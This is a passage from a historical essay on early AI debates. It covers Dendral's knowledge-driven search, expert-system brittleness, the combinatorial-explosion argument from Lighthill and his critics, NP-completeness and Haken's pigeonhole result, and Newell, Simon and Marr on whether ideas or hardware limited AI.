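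Computing speed also limited expert systems. The original Lisp version was too slow for production, so Digital rewrote the underlying rule language to run faster. Bobrow and colleagues thought that the fast, cheap Lisp machines on sale by 1986 might have made this unnecessary. The oil services company Schlumberger had the same trouble with a program for interpreting borehole measurements, and moved it to a different computer. Bobrow and colleagues also judged that programs that reason from basic principles, such as one that worked out how electronic circuits behave, were usually too slow for large practical problems on existing computers. So expert systems relied on specialists' shortcuts partly because reasoning from basic principles took too long.

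### From 42,867,912 structures to one

Dendral gave Lenat and Feigenbaum a way to compare knowledge with hardware in numbers. Chemists often know which atoms a molecule contains but not how they connect. One way to find out is to use a mass spectrometer, which bombards the molecules with electrons, breaks them up and sorts the charged fragments by mass. Dendral worked back from the fragments to the structure. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993), in *DENDRAL*, looking back on the project, described three stages:

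1. Plan: use the spectrum to infer which groups of atoms the molecule must contain, or cannot contain.
2. Generate: produce every structure that fits these constraints, each exactly once. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg devised the original procedure.
3. Test: predict the spectrum that each structure would give, compare it with the real one, and reject the structures that fit badly.

Lenat and Feigenbaum took the formula C₂₀H₄₃N (20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom) and listed how many structures remained as Dendral used more sources of knowledge. The last column here gives the reduction at each step.

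| Source of knowledge | Structures left | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Topology (the limits of three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 | |
| Valences (how many bonds each kind of atom forms) | 14,715,814 | 2.9-fold |
| Rules of thumb for the mass spectrum | 1,284,792 | 11-fold |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2-fold |
| Rules for interpreting NMR data | 1 | 1,074,648-fold |

The valence step removes any structure in which, for example, a carbon atom has five bonds instead of four. The mass spectrum then rules out structures that would have broken into different fragments, and basic chemistry rules out more. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which is measured with a different instrument, gives information about the surroundings of the hydrogen atoms in a molecule. Adding the NMR rules left only one structure.

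Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked that by 1995 one could perhaps speed up a blind search 43-million-fold with a machine of 43 million processors. But even in 1965, one could instead talk to the chemists who routinely solved such problems and write down what they knew.

The numbers support this claim much less than they seem to. Valences, the mass spectrum and basic chemistry together cut the candidates by a factor of 40. The remaining factor of about a million came with the NMR data, a new measurement that also led to new rules. Feigenbaum had acknowledged this in 1977, writing that his group, faced with over 1.25 million candidates, added "another source of data and knowledge", and that the same thing had happened dozens of times.

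Picking one structure out of 1,074,648 takes about 20 bits of information, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. General rules can exclude structures that never occur, but choosing among the rest requires a measurement. Dendral needed the rules to interpret the NMR readings, but without the readings it would have been left with about a million candidates, however many processors it had.

The figure of 43 million processors is also misleading. That many would be necessary only if the blind search had to finish in the time it takes to examine one structure, and a chemist could wait longer. If generating a structure and checking it against all the data took 10,000 instructions, a KA10 would need about 13 days to search all 42,867,912 structures. The largest scientific computers of the mid-1970s, which were around 100 times as fast, would need about three hours. The program would still need rules for predicting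 what the instruments would show, but not the planning stage. For somewhat larger molecules, the blind search would take too long, because the number of structures rises so steeply with the number of atoms.

Dendral also relied heavily on search. Lindsay and colleagues called its exhaustive generator the central feature of the programs. According to Feigenbaum, no human could rival the generator when chemists supplied the constraints and there were no instrument data to interpret. When Dendral had to interpret instrument data, it rivalled experts only on the few families of molecules for which chemists had given it specialist rules. This supports the knowledge principle for those families, but the program's broadest advantage over people came from enumerating every possibility.

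The way the group built Dendral is better evidence for the principle. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007), Feigenbaum said the experiments of about 1966 to 1968 were like a titration. His group added more and more chemical knowledge to a fairly ordinary program, and the answers kept improving although the search method hardly changed. He summed up the result in the slogan "in the knowledge lies the power".

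These experiments show that knowledge mattered more than refinements to the search method, but not that it mattered more than hardware, because nobody ran the program on a much faster computer. Feigenbaum recalled working on "1/Nth of a PDP-10", which made the group hesitant to take on very large numbers of combinations. Lindsay and colleagues wrote that Dendral's success, at a time when more general systems were failing, "does not, of course, decide the issue of better approach".

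### Tasks that suited the method

By 1987 there were thousands of expert systems, but their builders had chosen tasks that the method could handle. Bobrow and colleagues recommended problems that take an expert an hour or two, because shorter problems probably needed only simpler technology and longer ones usually required too much knowledge. The group called common sense a "tar pit" and also advised against tasks involving English, complicated spatial models, complex causes or human intentions. They turned down a request for a system to design device controllers because every controller was different.

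This was sensible advice for a company. It also means that the success of expert systems is weak evidence about the tasks they left out, including most of those Moravec thought needed more computing power. Lenat and Feigenbaum themselves listed perceptual and motor tasks among those where the knowledge principle might not apply or might even be harmful.

They thought other AI researchers had picked convenient problems. Most research, they wrote, dealt with very small problems that hardware and search could overpower, so the researchers never discovered how much knowledge a real problem requires. That is a fair criticism of work on puzzles and toy worlds, and the problems that Dendral and Mycin solved were hard for people. But how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how much computing it needs. Most people find seeing easy and mass spectrometry difficult, yet by Moravec's estimates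 seeing is the task that needs heavy computing.

### Brittleness

Expert systems fail abruptly at the edge of their subject, a weakness known as brittleness. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for skin diseases that examines a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. In another of their examples, somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still handle large parts, but not small ones that might fall through the hole. A typical factory scheduling program could not adapt, because it describes the machine at one fixed level of detail.

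Their solution was to give programs far more knowledge. Lenat had started Cyc, a project he would work on for decades, to write down by hand the common knowledge that writers assume their readers have. He and Feigenbaum thought that it would need under a million "frames", or structured entries, and would take about 200 person-years of work over roughly a decade, at a cost of $50 million. One of their three estimates of the number of frames used Minsky's figure of four new memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which comes to 800,000 over 200,000 hours. They set aside the much larger numbers that came from counting neurons and their connections because it was unclear how the brain stores memories, although Moravec had counted neurons despite a similar uncertainty.

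Lenat and Feigenbaum's most relevant evidence about hardware came from Eurisko, a program by Lenat that tried to learn by making discoveries. It ran for several thousand hours of processor time on half a dozen subjects. They had expected processor time to be the limit, but concluded that a lack of everyday knowledge held the program back. This comes closer to a test of hardware than anything in the Dendral experiments, because a long run on a slow computer can do the same work as a short run on a fast one. But it covers only a small part of the range in dispute, since a machine a million times faster would do 3,000 hours of that work in 11 seconds. Lenat and Feigenbaum also had not yet shown that everyday knowledge would solve the problem.

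### The cost of writing knowledge down

In 1977, Feigenbaum was already calling knowledge acquisition the "bottleneck problem". Experts cannot simply dictate their rules, because they know more than they are aware of and much of it isn't in textbooks. He told the Computer History Museum that his group drew in the chemist Carl Djerassi by deliberately showing him poor results. When Djerassi called them stupid, the group asked what he knew about mass spectrometry that they didn't.

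Writing down the answers for Dendral alone took thousands of hours. Knowledge can also go out of date quickly. A team at Xerox spent three months on a prototype for diagnosing faults in a disk drive and then had to pause for another three. By the time they resumed, the company had replaced the drive with a simpler one, which made the prototype useless.

The labour of coding knowledge by hand was not getting much cheaper. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the rate of hand-coding to stay fairly constant, and their estimate for Cyc works out at about 5,000 entries per person per year. Meanwhile, the cost of computing was falling roughly tenfold every five years over the long run. A method that could turn computing into knowledge would therefore have a growing advantage over hand-coding.

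Feigenbaum's group had built such a method, called Meta-Dendral. It searched possible rules of mass spectrometry and kept the ones that known spectra supported. In some tests it recreated rules that experts had supplied. It also found rules that chemists had not fully worked out for a family of complex ringed molecules, and a major chemistry journal published them in 1976. The program worked only on narrow classes of compounds. Feigenbaum later recalled that he was greatly disappointed when this line of research ended.

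By 1987 Edward Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat believed that a program must know a great deal before it can learn quickly, so people would have to write the first large body of knowledge by hand. They dismissed the hope that a learning program could start from scratch, as well as the hope that a neural network would succeed if it were big enough. Their evidence came from programs run on the machines of the time, so it didn't show what the same methods could do with far more computing power.

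### Knowledge as stored search

One could also deny that knowledge and computing are alternatives. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that people often regard knowledge as "compiled search", the saved result of a search already done. Djerassi's rules fit this description, since he had learned them by looking at thousands of spectra. On this view, Dendral used the results of years of computation in chemists' brains. If Moravec was even roughly right about the brain's computing power, that was far more computation than a PDP-10 could have done.

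Lenat and Feigenbaum replied that searching often takes a lot of work but its results are easy to keep, which is why people can know about electricity without flying a kite in a thunderstorm. They added that search itself depends on knowledge, because somebody has to know enough to state the problem and choose a method. These are good reasons to use knowledge wherever people can supply it, but when they can't, a program has to find the answers itself, and its speed then matters a great deal.

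A lot therefore depends on how much of their knowledge people can put into words. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that he did not believe in tacit knowledge, because an interviewer who worked through specific cases could always get experts to state what they knew. His experience was with scientists and doctors, who had learned much of their skill as adults and could discuss it. In 1987 he and Lenat acknowledged that evolution had given newborn babies brains well suited to learning, and senses that already pick out edges, shapes and motion. No expert could explain in an interview how to pick these out.

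## The combinatorial explosion as an argument against faster machines

When nobody can put the necessary knowledge into words, a program has to search for its answers, and a faster machine searches faster. Most AI researchers of the 1970s still expected little from the extra speed. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the solution, and they thought this growth, which they called the combinatorial explosion, would outweigh almost any gain in hardware. Lenat and Feigenbaum later made a version of this argument when they remarked that speed removes only a constant factor. The argument rests on simple mathematics, so we can work out how much it proves.

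### How much depth a faster machine buys

Suppose a program has to find a sequence of *d* steps and has *b* choices at each step, where *b* is the branching factor. There are *b*² possible sequences of two steps and *b*^*d* of *d* steps. With 30 choices at each step, there are 900 sequences of two steps, 27,000 of three and 810,000 of four.

Now give the program a machine that is *s* times faster, and the same amount of time. It can examine *s* times as many sequences. If this takes it *x* levels deeper, then *b*^(*d*+*x*) = *s* × *b*^*d*. Dividing both sides by *b*^*d* leaves *b*^*x* = *s*, so

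*x* = log *s* / log *b*.

The original depth has dropped out, so a given speed-up adds the same number of levels to a shallow search as to a deep one. The last column below is for a speed-up of a million, the size of the gap Moravec estimated.

| Branching factor | Levels gained, 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
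| 5 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 19.9 |

A KA10 executed about 380,000 instructions per second. If generating and checking a sequence took 1,000 instructions, the machine could examine about 1.4 million sequences in an hour. With a branching factor of 30, it could search four levels deep in that time. A machine a million times faster would reach eight. If the solution were 30 steps long, the faster machine would still need more than 10²⁸ years to try every sequence of that length.

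A good heuristic helps much more than a faster machine. Suppose a rule of thumb lets the program ignore five out of every six choices, which cuts the branching factor from 30 to 5. The KA10 can then search almost nine levels deep in an hour, slightly deeper than a machine a million times faster can without the rule. The heuristic may discard the right answer, but gains like this help explain why people who had found a few such rules weren't impressed by faster hardware.

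### Lighthill's version

The best-known statement of the argument came from a critic of AI, James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician famous for his work on fluids. In 1972 he surveyed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He had never worked in AI and spent two months reading and talking to people. The Council published his survey with four commentaries as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*, and British support for AI research soon shrank.

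Lighthill thought AI had disappointed almost everywhere, and he gave one general cause, the failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. He meant that the number of ways to group the elements of a knowledge store grows explosively with the store's size. A store of 100 facts contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, while a store of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. On this account, the more a program knows, the more combinations it has to search to find useful ones.

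Lighthill's claim about hardware concerned theorem proving. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had hoped to turn results in mathematical logic directly into programs that would start from axioms and apply rules of inference mechanically. In principle, such a program eventually finds a proof of any theorem that has one. But according to Lighthill, the people most involved now emphasised that the combinatorial explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

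He named none of these people and described no experiment, so his readers could not tell how much extra power anyone had tried or how much it had helped. The claim is still plausible. A theorem prover that can combine any two of 100 statements has 4,950 possible next steps. Even if that number stayed fixed, a machine a million times faster would search fewer than two steps further ahead, and in practice the number rises with every new statement the program derives.

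Lighthill found that the programs that worked were those with a great deal of human knowledge about the problem built in. Dendral was his best example. He concluded that the intelligence in such programs was mostly human and that the computer contributed "its speed, reliability and biddability". General-purpose programs seemed to him as remote as ever.

Lighthill also reported several cases in which machines were too slow. He listed limited computer power among the reasons robots worked only in tiny worlds such as a chessboard or a table of blocks. Programs needed a discouraging amount of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes. Winograd's program SHRDLU needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about its blocks. A faster machine would have helped immediately with all of these problems. Yet Lighthill predicted that the explosion would "violently"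 oppose any extension of SHRDLU to a much wider world, and he did not estimate how quickly the work would grow.

### The replies

John McCarthy disputed the history in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, writing that the field had recognised the explosion from the beginning and that a heuristic, in the usual meaning of the word, is a device for reducing it. He was right. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955, which he helped write, had already dismissed trying every possible answer, and the Logic Theorist pruned its searches from the start. McCarthy did admit that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving.

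He thought Lighthill had missed the real difficulty, which was finding ways to represent knowledge of the world inside a program. He wrote that most AI researchers believed they had to make progress on representation before programs could acquire much knowledge by themselves.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, wrote the longest commentary in the Council's volume. He called the explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against basic research in AI, and replied that researchers had known about it for years. He added that it would be "a dull subject indeed" if computers could behave intelligently just by crunching through huge searches, and described such a solution as impossible and scientifically uninteresting. Calling it uninteresting is a judgement of taste, since a dull method can still work, and it resembles the snobbery that Moravec complained about four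 years later.

Sutherland had a better answer to Lighthill's complaint that people supplied the heuristics. He argued that a good heuristic expresses a deep understanding of a subject, so working out how to program and use one is a scientific problem in its own right. Lighthill also doubted that heuristics could control the explosion in a program with a very large store of knowledge. Sutherland thought it was too early to know and called the doubt almost an act of faith. He conceded that no solution was in sight to the problem of making programs create their own heuristics.

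Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, illustrated heuristics with the rule that a traveller from Cambridge to Edinburgh should first go to London. The rule is not always reliable, but it saves the traveller from studying every railway line. Needham asked whether any general principles lay behind such rules. He knew of one, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about finding the shortest route through a network. Their method always extends the route with the lowest total of distance covered so far and estimated distance remaining. It is guaranteed to find the shortest route if the estimate is never too high. On a road map, the straight-line distance is a suitable estimate because no road can be shorter. Needham doubted that researchers would find many more such principles.

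Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, thought researchers had already found quite a few ways to limit the combinatorial explosion, including methods for pruning search trees and for dividing a problem into smaller ones. Some of these need very little knowledge of the subject. Alpha-beta pruning, for example, lets a program playing a two-player game stop examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than another it has already considered. This never changes the program's choice of move. At best, it reduces the number of positions examined to roughly its square root, which is like cutting the branching factor from 30 to about 5.5.

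Dividing a problem can save even more work. A ten-step search with ten choices at each step has ten billion sequences. If the program has a halfway point that the solution must pass through, it can do two five-step searches instead, with a total of 200,000 sequences, which reduces the work by a factor of 50,000. But somebody, or some other part of the program, has to find the halfway point.

Michie and Sutherland both wanted British researchers to have PDP-10s, mainly so they could run American software. Neither argued that more speed would help with the combinatorial explosion. Nobody on either side gave a branching factor or a running time for an actual program. With those figures, they could have begun to distinguish searches that were hopeless on any machine from searches that were merely too slow on a PDP-10.

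### Knowledge in place of search

Lighthill and the AI researchers he criticised therefore largely agreed that programs need knowledge. Lighthill saw this as a reason to split AI up among the subjects that could supply the knowledge, such as control engineering and psychology, while the researchers made giving programs knowledge the focus of their work.

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture, gave the fullest account of the reasoning. It described all problem solving as search, and intelligence as the ability to avoid most of that search. One of its examples was the equation 7*x* + 3 = 2*x* + 18. A program could try one number after another, but a program that knows some algebra subtracts 2*x* from both sides, subtracts 3, and divides by 5 to get *x* = 3. It has only one sensible thing to do at each step, so its branching factor is one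 and there is no combinatorial explosion.

Newell and Simon wrote that selecting promising steps usually slows the combinatorial explosion without preventing it, so programs also need ways to decide where to search next. They called such techniques "weak methods", for use when a program lacks the knowledge to go straight to the answer. Strong chess players seemed to need very little search. According to Newell and Simon, grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, while chess programs sometimes explored a million. They thought a master recognises about 50,000 patterns on the board and uses each as a cue for what to do.

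Because the search can always explode, they argued, nobody should count on "brute force" to make up for a program's lack of knowledge, however large and fast the machine. They acknowledged that nothing known in theory ruled out good chess by brute force. They based their pessimism on the modest results that existing programs had achieved on the machines of the time.

Newell and Simon's warning also rested on only one comparison, between a program without knowledge on a fast machine and a knowledgeable program on an ordinary one. They did not compare the same knowledgeable program on slow and fast machines. That comparison mattered most to somebody like Moravec, who already had a vision program and wanted to run it more often.

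### What complexity theory added

While AI researchers were running into the explosion in practice, theorists were trying to find out which problems it affects. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, *n*, and the type of growth determines how much a faster machine helps.

| Work grows in proportion to | Largest problem solvable in the same time on a machine a million times faster |
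|---|---|
| *n* | 1,000,000 times as large |
| *n*² | 1,000 times as large |
| *n*³ | 100 times as large |
| 2^*n* | Larger by 20 |

The first three rows show polynomial growth, in which the work rises as a fixed power of *n*. Theorists usually treat a problem as manageable if a program can solve it in polynomial time.

In 1971 the Toronto mathematician Stephen Cook connected this idea to theorem proving in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*. He considered formulas built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". Some of these formulas, called tautologies, are true whether their simple statements are true or false. The obvious way to recognise a tautology is to try every combination of true and false, but a formula with *n* simple statements has 2^*n* combinations, which is about a quadrillion for 50 statements.

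Cook proved that a fast method for recognising tautologies would give a fast method for an enormous range of other problems. The range, known as NP, includes every problem for which a proposed solution is easy to check, even if it is hard to find. His proof works by turning a computation into a formula:

1. Take a simple machine that checks proposed solutions in polynomial time.
2. For each step of its run, introduce simple statements about its condition, such as "at step 5, square 3 of the tape holds a 1".
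3. Write a formula requiring these statements to describe a legal run that ends with the machine accepting a solution.
4. Test whether any combination of true and false statements satisfies the formula. One does so exactly when the problem has a solution, and none does exactly when the formula's negation is a tautology.

The formula is only polynomially longer than the original problem, so the translation adds little time. In 1972 Richard Karp, at Berkeley, showed that 21 familiar problems are equally hard in this sense, among them packing a knapsack, scheduling jobs and colouring the points of a network so that no two neighbours share a colour. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Such problems became known as NP-complete, and they turned out to include many of the planning and scheduling problems that interested AI researchers.

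None of this proved that the problems are hard. Cook wrote that he could not give a lower bound on the time needed to recognise tautologies, and that proving the task takes more than polynomial time would be a major breakthrough. He had not even found examples that forced Davis and Putnam's well-known procedure for the task to take more than polynomial time.

No one has yet proved that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time method, an assumption written P ≠ NP. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who believes it, wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. In November 2026 Anthropic proved an algebraic counterpart, which concerns the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this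 doesn't settle P ≠ NP, because ordinary programs may be much more powerful than programs limited to algebra.

A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has turned out to be false. It held that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula can be made true, takes fully exponential time in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a method found by a Claude model, and OpenAI announced its own refutation. OpenAI's method, at least, changes nothing in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that it still amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one.

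Even if P ≠ NP, as most theorists believe, that is a poor reason to prefer knowledge to hardware, because the limit would apply to every method. No heuristic or store of human knowledge would let an ordinary program solve all cases of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. Humans presumably cannot do this either, so a machine would not need to do it to match human intelligence.

NP-completeness is also about worst cases. The problems people meet in practice may be much easier, because they have structure that a program can exploit. Fortnow pointed out that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about". Researchers have to run programs to find out whether this holds for a particular kind of problem, and in the 1970s machine speed limited how many they could run.

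The theorem provers that Lighthill discussed faced an even harder problem in theory, because they worked in the predicate calculus, a richer logic that can make statements about "all" and "some" objects. Cook noted that no computable limit based on a formula's length can be set on how long a procedure will take to find a proof when one exists. In the worst case, then, any machine is too slow, whatever program it runs. Mathematicians still prove theorems because they are interested in the ones with proofs short enough to find.

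### Pigeons and resolution

A theorem about resolution, published in 1985, relied on no unproved assumption. Resolution is a rule of inference that many theorem provers had used since the mid-1960s. From "A or B" and "not A, or C", it concludes "B or C". To prove a statement, a program assumes the opposite and applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction.

Armin Haken tested the method on the pigeonhole principle, which holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two. For ten pigeons and nine holes, the program starts with 90 simple statements of the form "pigeon 4 is in hole 7". Ten clauses require every pigeon to be in some hole, and 405 more prevent any two pigeons from sharing one. These 415 clauses cannot all be true, and the program has to prove this.

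Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the length of the shortest resolution proof of a pigeonhole formula grows faster than any polynomial in the formula's length, and exponentially in the number of pigeons. Cook and Pitassi (1990), in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs*, reported that later authors extended his technique to obtain exponential lower bounds on the size of resolution proofs.

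Haken showed that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. With enough pigeons, no computer could even write the proof down, which is strong evidence that faster hardware cannot make up for a bad method. But the result counts equally against heuristics, which help a program find a short proof among many long ones, because resolution has no short proof of this principle.

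A slightly richer language does help. Extended resolution lets the program name new combinations of statements, and Haken noted that this allows proofs of polynomial length for the same formulas. One such proof assumes that no two pigeons share a hole, then removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves to the removed pigeon's hole. The remaining pigeons still don't share holes. Repeating this eventually puts two pigeons in one hole, which contradicts the assumption.

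The new names help with the pigeon problem in the same way that a better description helped Evans's puzzle program, and the famous puzzle about covering a mutilated chessboard with dominoes illustrates a similar point. The theorem therefore gives some support to researchers who trusted in better representations. But it came too late to have shaped opinion in the 1970s, and it covers only one rule of inference and certain families of formulas. We can infer very little from it about how much computing a program needs to see a chair or understand a sentence.

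### Where the argument loses its force

Even for ordinary tree search, the case against faster hardware is weaker than it first appears. With a branching factor of 30, a machine a million times faster can search about four levels deeper. If a heuristic cuts the branching factor to 5, the same speedup adds almost nine levels. Better heuristics therefore made faster hardware more valuable, though AI researchers usually presented the two as alternatives.

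Hardware was also improving exponentially, which offset the exponential growth of the search tree and let search depth increase steadily. If the computing power that a given sum buys grows tenfold every five years, roughly the long-run rate, a search with a branching factor of 30 gains one level about every seven years. With a branching factor of 5 it gains one every three and a half years, and with a branching factor of 2, one every 18 months.

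The value of faster hardware depends heavily on the problem. Suppose a solution is 30 steps long, and start from what a KA10 could search in an hour. At a branching factor of 30, hardware would need almost two centuries of improvement to reach the solution, which justifies the pessimism about unguided theorem provers. At a branching factor of 2, it would need about 15 years. A program may also benefit long before it can search all the way to a solution. In computer chess, for example, each extra level of depth improved play. Researchers could not tell from the general argument about combinatorial explosion which of these cases applied to their problem.

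Much of what people wanted from AI does not involve this kind of search. The simple operations in Moravec's vision programs, such as subtracting the average brightness of the surrounding points, take a fixed amount of work for each point in the picture, so doubling the picture's width and height quadruples the work. This is the first row of the complexity table, so a machine a million times faster can do the same job in a millionth of the time. By Moravec's figures, such a machine would cut the time for one operation on a million-pixel picture from 160 seconds to 160 microseconds.

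In later stages of vision, the number of possible interpretations can grow exponentially. In a line drawing of some blocks, each line may be an outward edge, an inward edge, or the boundary of an object lying on one side of the line or the other. With four possibilities per line, a drawing of 20 lines has about a trillion combinations. Knowledge of how lines can meet at a corner removes most of them. Sutherland described how programs used such knowledge to correct mistakes in finding the lines, since pictures from the real world are always noisy. He also pointed out that researchers had not appreciated how complex the processing was until they tried giving machines raw pictures. A program needs lines or other features to apply its knowledge to, and extracting them from millions of points was slow on a PDP-10, even though that work does not grow exponentially.

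Both sides partly recognised this. Newell and Simon attributed part of the human advantage in perception to the built-in parallel processing of the eye and ear, a hardware explanation. Lighthill wrote that the nervous system uses specialised hardware very economically, and that ingenious software might never reproduce some of its abilities. None of the three tried to estimate how fast an ordinary computer would need to be to do the same work.

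## The view that ideas were missing and existing machines were fast enough

Few AI researchers tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to see or think, partly because their theories of intelligence did not depend on the machine. Any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. If thinking consists of running the right program, the choice of computer matters little, and the field mainly lacks ideas for that program. John McCarthy believed that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for human-level intelligence, and he told Moravec so in written comments on the memo about raw power.

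### Intelligence as the manipulation of symbols

The best-known theory of this kind is the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Newell and Simon put forward in their Turing Award lecture. They defined a physical symbol system as one that combines symbols, which are physical patterns such as the states of memory cells, into structures called expressions. It also has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object, such as a chess piece, or for a process that the system can carry out. A computer running Lisp fits this definition, and Newell and Simon believed that a human being does too.

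According to the hypothesis, a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that people can organise any large enough physical symbol system to be intelligent. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, from which doctors know to look for a germ but not which one. Their evidence was that programs could do a growing range of tasks, that some programs successfully imitated how people solve problems, and that no rival theory was equally specific. They accepted that the hypothesis could be false.

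Newell and Simon's hypothesis contains no numbers. The phrase "of sufficient size" leaves open everything Moravec was trying to estimate, and they required intelligent behaviour only "within some limits of speed and complexity". Someone could accept the hypothesis and still think that a PDP-10 was a million times too slow. Their definition also requires that the system can hold an essentially unlimited number of expressions, whereas a program on a PDP-10 had very little memory.

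Newell and Simon knew that different computers may need very different amounts of time and space for the same computation. Suppose a machine a million times faster than a PDP-10 can recognise a face in half a second. A PDP-10 running the same program would reach the same answer, but it would take almost six days. That delay might be acceptable for a mathematical proof, but not for a robot that needs to know who has just walked in. If their physical symbol system hypothesis is true, a machine does not need neurons to think, but we still don't know how long its thinking will take.

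Their theory of search started from the limits of hardware. They wrote that symbol systems need heuristics because such systems can carry out only so many steps in the time available, and they set aside imaginary systems that could follow every branch of a growing search at once. At the end of the lecture, they said that the rate of progress over the next quarter of a century would depend on computing power and, probably more important, on the number of talented young computer scientists who joined the field.

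### The knowledge level

In August 1980 Newell gave the first presidential address of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which moved the discussion further from hardware. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1981) starts from the fact that engineers describe the same computer at several levels: voltages at the circuit level, bits at the logic level, and the expressions that a program manipulates at the symbol level. Each level rests on the one below, but a programmer can do good work while knowing almost nothing about logic circuits.

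Newell proposed another level above the program, where a description includes only what an agent knows, what it wants and what it can do. He assumed that if an agent knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. This is enough for many everyday predictions. If a friend knows where a restaurant is and has agreed to meet you there, you can expect her to turn up even if you have no theory of her brain.

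Describing an agent by its knowledge leaves out how fast it computes. Newell set no limit on how much an agent can know, and he treated it as knowing everything that follows from what it knows. In chess, the rules determine the best move in every position, so in this sense anyone who knows the rules also knows the best move. A beginner and a perfect player have the same knowledge of the game, but they differ in how much of it they can work out in the time available, which depends on processing.

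Newell acknowledged that the knowledge level was "radically incomplete". He gave the example of someone who has only briefly studied a new set of axioms and cannot know all their consequences. He summarized the relation between the levels as "Representation = Knowledge + Access", and pointed out that access is a computation and therefore uses computing resources. He also distinguished the knowledge needed to solve a problem from the processing needed to use it "in real time and real space". By his account, Mycin's main contribution was knowledge, while Hans Berliner's backgammon program had improved radically through better processing, without new knowledge of the game.

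Newell thought AI researchers already talked in terms of the knowledge level. While designing a program, they would say that a table held a piece of knowledge before anybody had written the procedure to extract it. He noted that the procedure, once found, might take too much time or space to be usable. The habit was convenient because it let researchers decide what a program should do before working out how. It also let them discuss what a program ought to know without asking whether their computer could use that knowledge.

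### Marr's levels

David Marr separated the problem from the machinery for a different reason. He began as a brain theorist and in 1969 published a theory of the cerebellum as a memory for learning movements. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) recalled his disappointment that even a correct theory of this kind would not tell anyone how to program a mechanical arm. Physiologists had found brain cells that respond to the sight of a hand, but nobody could use this finding to write a program that recognises hands. Marr moved to MIT's AI laboratory to find out what was difficult about seeing by trying to make a computer see.

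Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, distinguished four levels at which one can explain a system that processes information:

1. The computation: what the system works out.
2. The algorithm: the procedure it follows.
3. The mechanisms: devices such as adders and memories.
4. The components: transistors or neurons.

*Marr's Approach to Vision* (Poggio, 1981) describes the better-known later version, which has three levels: computational theory, algorithm and implementation. Marr considered computational theory the most neglected level and also the most important, because he thought the structure of perception depends more on the problem than on the hardware.

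He applied this to stereo vision, the task that had convinced Moravec that the PDP-10 was too slow. To judge depth, a program has to find the same point in two pictures taken from slightly different positions, and many points look alike. Marr and Poggio used two facts about the physical world. A mark on a surface can be in only one place at a time, so each mark in one picture should match at most one in the other. Matter also holds together, so depth should change smoothly almost everywhere. A programmer can use these facts to decide which matches to prefer, whatever the machine. Vision research had been missing ideas like these, and speed alone would not have supplied them.

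But Marr wrote that the algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. His example was the Fourier transform, which gives how much of each frequency a signal contains. Somebody with fast digital memory and adders would use the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm from 1965, while somebody with a laser and photographic plates would compute the same thing optically.

The Fourier transform also shows how much a good idea can help. For a signal of a million points, the obvious method takes about a trillion steps and the fast one about 20 million, so the better algorithm saves as much time as a computer 50,000 times faster. This is close to the 100,000-fold gap Moravec estimated for vision, and it was reasonable to hope for more ideas of the same kind. Still, at ten instructions per step, the fast method would have taken about nine minutes on a KA10.

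### The mutilated chessboard

AI researchers' favourite example of an idea that beats computing power was a puzzle about covering a chessboard with dominoes. Each domino is the size of two adjoining squares, so 32 dominoes cover the board's 64 squares exactly. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain after two opposite corners are cut off.

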